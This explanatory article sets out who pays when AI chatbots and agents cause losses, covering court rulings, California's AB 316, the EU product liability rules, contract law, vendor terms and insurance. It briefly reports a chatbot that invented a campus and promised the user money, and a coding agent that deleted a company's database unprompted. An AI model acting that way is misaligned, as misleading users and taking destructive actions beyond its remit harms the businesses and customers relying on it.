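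The ruling has little formal authority, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written evidence, and neither side had a lawyer. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. Since the claim required proof that the airline had been careless, a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have won.

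A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised to pay the user 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI has no legal status of its own and rejected the claim. The law firm Gowling WLG says the court asked whether the developer was at fault and didn't treat the promise as the developer's own.

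Neither ruling treats the AI as someone who can be sued. The rulings may differ partly because of what the user in each case could reasonably believe. An airline's chatbot describing the airline's own fares is more credible than a general chatbot offering a large sum of money.

### Courts and agents that act

Both chatbots only made statements and took no other action. The most prominent appeal ruling on an agent that did take action concerns who is using a website when an agent shops there, not who pays for a mistake. Amazon had sued Perplexity over the AI browser Comet under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts.

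*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how technical details mattered to the ruling. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. It exchanges screenshots and instructions with Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool, and that the person using it is the one who enters Amazon's system.

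If the user is the one who acts, a company whose agent enters a system without permission may be the defendant. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against them.

Developers can't rely much on the ruling either. ZwillGen, a law firm, infers that a developer isn't automatically responsible for what its agent does. But the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other claims, including negligence. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and connects to websites from there. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*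 (2026).

A lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face may test a developer's liability more directly. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Because OpenAI built and ran those agents, the case won't settle how a developer and a business customer should divide a loss, even if the group wins.

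### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers deployers as well as developers, and both businesses and consumers can benefit from it.

California's ban on the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously is narrower than it may sound. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that nobody had yet used that defence successfully, and that plaintiffs must still prove every part of a claim. Business groups feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system worked, but the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

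If the online shop's agent charges a customer twice, the shop can't avoid liability by saying that the agent decided to do it. If the shop then sues the agent's developer, the developer can't use that defense either, but it can point out that the shop gave the agent an unlimited key, or that the contract limits what the shop can claim.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, but only individuals can claim under it. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Software counts as a product, and a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if someone else built the model. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

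The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers two kinds of loss that agents can cause:

- **Property.** An individual can claim for damaged property unless they used it exclusively for work.
- **Data.** An individual can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if they did not use it for work at all.

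A freelance photographer who keeps family pictures and client work on one laptop could therefore claim for the laptop and the family pictures, but not for the client work. If a free backup exists, the photographer may have no financial loss to claim for. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a mistaken payment, or data leaks, which remain under data protection law.

Where the directive applies, a manufacturer can't use its contract to exclude liability for a defective product, and it owes no less if an attacker was involved. The directive's introduction says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may try that defence, but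 published reports of agents deleting data will make it harder to use for such deletions.

### When an agent's deal binds the company

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the online shop's agent orders 5,000 boxes when the manager wanted 500, the shop will normally have to honour the order.

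The same act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct them. This helps a customer who types the wrong quantity, but not a company whose own agent makes that mistake.

A company may escape the loss if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The software followed fixed rules, so the court asked what its programmer had known when writing it, and found that he hadn't known of any mistake. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, whose developer doesn't write a rule for each deal.

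The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting has a more suitable test. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if that party knew or should have known that the agent's user could not reasonably have expected the action. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

Payments are harder to undo. If a US bank follows a commercially reasonable security procedure, it can generally treat a business's payment order as genuine, and an agent with the right credentials will pass that procedure. A signed mandate can help show what the company approved, but the bank may owe nothing if the agent stayed within the mandate's terms.

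### Duties to report data breaches

A company that loses data can also have a legal duty to report it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The definition of a breach includes accidental destruction and loss, so the duty may apply when an agent deletes customer records, even if no outsider sees the records.

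US state breach notification laws mostly cover data obtained without permission, so a deletion alone usually doesn't require notification. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. EU governments have been negotiating simpler reporting rules, and drafts such as one from the Council of the EU (2026) include a single national entry point for reports. The existing rules apply until a change takes effect.

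The table shows how little of this helps a business recover its own losses.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Effect on a business that loses data or money |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who sues over harm from AI | Removes one excuse, but the business still has to prove its claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals | No claim for the business's own loss |
| Electronic-agent rules | Anyone who makes a contract | Usually hold the business to its agent's deal |
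| Breach reporting | People whose data the business holds | Adds costs and deadlines |

### What vendors promise in their terms

For most businesses, the contract with the supplier therefore matters more than any of these rules. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic excluded liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and generally capped each company's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a business that paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however large its loss.

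Both companies promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims. That protection is useful to a publisher, but it doesn't cover a deleted database. Customers also had to judge for themselves whether the model's output suited their purpose.

A liability cap tied to fees makes sense to a supplier, which can't see what customers connect to its model and would otherwise have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses. The cap also means the supplier bears almost none of the cost of a large failure. Big customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, and courts in many places won't enforce a cap in cases of gross negligence or deliberate harm. A small company will usually have to accept the standard terms, so it should read the current ones before giving an agent access to anything worth more than a year's fees.

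### What insurers cover

An ordinary general liability policy is poorly suited to these losses. It covers other people's claims for injury or property damage, and the standard American wording doesn't count electronic data as property. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI.

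Exclusions in professional liability policies could matter more, because those policies cover a software company when its customers sue over bad service. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies that applies to almost any use of AI. A company that doesn't know to look for the clause could lose this protection at renewal without noticing.

Cyber insurance is more promising. Many policies pay to restore data and replace lost income after an attack, and some also cover an accidental system failure. A deletion by the company's own agent using a valid key might not count as either, so the company should ask its insurer in writing before it needs to claim.

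A few insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might therefore not cover an agent's mistakes if they were no more frequent than its tests predicted. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and links insurance to the result. This gives companies a reason to fix problems early, but such policies are too new to have much of a record of paying claims.

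### Working through a loss like PocketOS's

Suppose a small software company suffers a similar deletion. It spends $20,000 on emergency work, gives customers $30,000 in credits and loses $50,000 in future business. It pays $200 a month for its coding tool and $500 a month for hosting, and both contracts cap the vendor's liability at the usual 12 months' fees. These figures are invented, since PocketOS hasn't published its costs.

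The company first has to identify the right defendants, and some reports of the PocketOS case name the wrong companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but a separate company made it. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) mentions an Amazon key, but the agent used one from Railway.

| Possible payer | Best argument | What could defeat it | Likely recovery |
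|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the coding tool | The tool let a destructive command run without asking | The cap, the exclusion of lost profits, the company's own careless handling of keys | At most $2,400 |
| Developer of the model | The model deleted something nobody had asked it to touch | No direct contract; courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss | Probably nothing |
| Hosting company | It issued an overly powerful key without a warning and offered no undo | The cap, and warnings in its documentation | At most $6,000 |
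| Cyber insurer | The policy covers accidental system failure | An AI exclusion, or a narrow definition of failure | Perhaps much of the $20,000, minus the deductible |

Even if the company won against both suppliers, it would recover at most $8,400 of its $100,000 loss, and its legal fees could easily exceed what it recovered. The EU directive wouldn't help, because the victim is a company and the data were used for work.

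The company's customers may have a better claim. A car rental firm that couldn't find its bookings had a contract with the software company, not with the maker of the agent. In California, the software company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It would have to rely on the liability limits in its contracts, and could have to pay for its customers' losses as well as its own.

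These claims all depend on evidence, so the company should save its logs and settings before anyone repairs the system. If the host restores everything for free, as Railway did, the company can claim only for the disruption, the loss that suppliers' terms are most likely to exclude.
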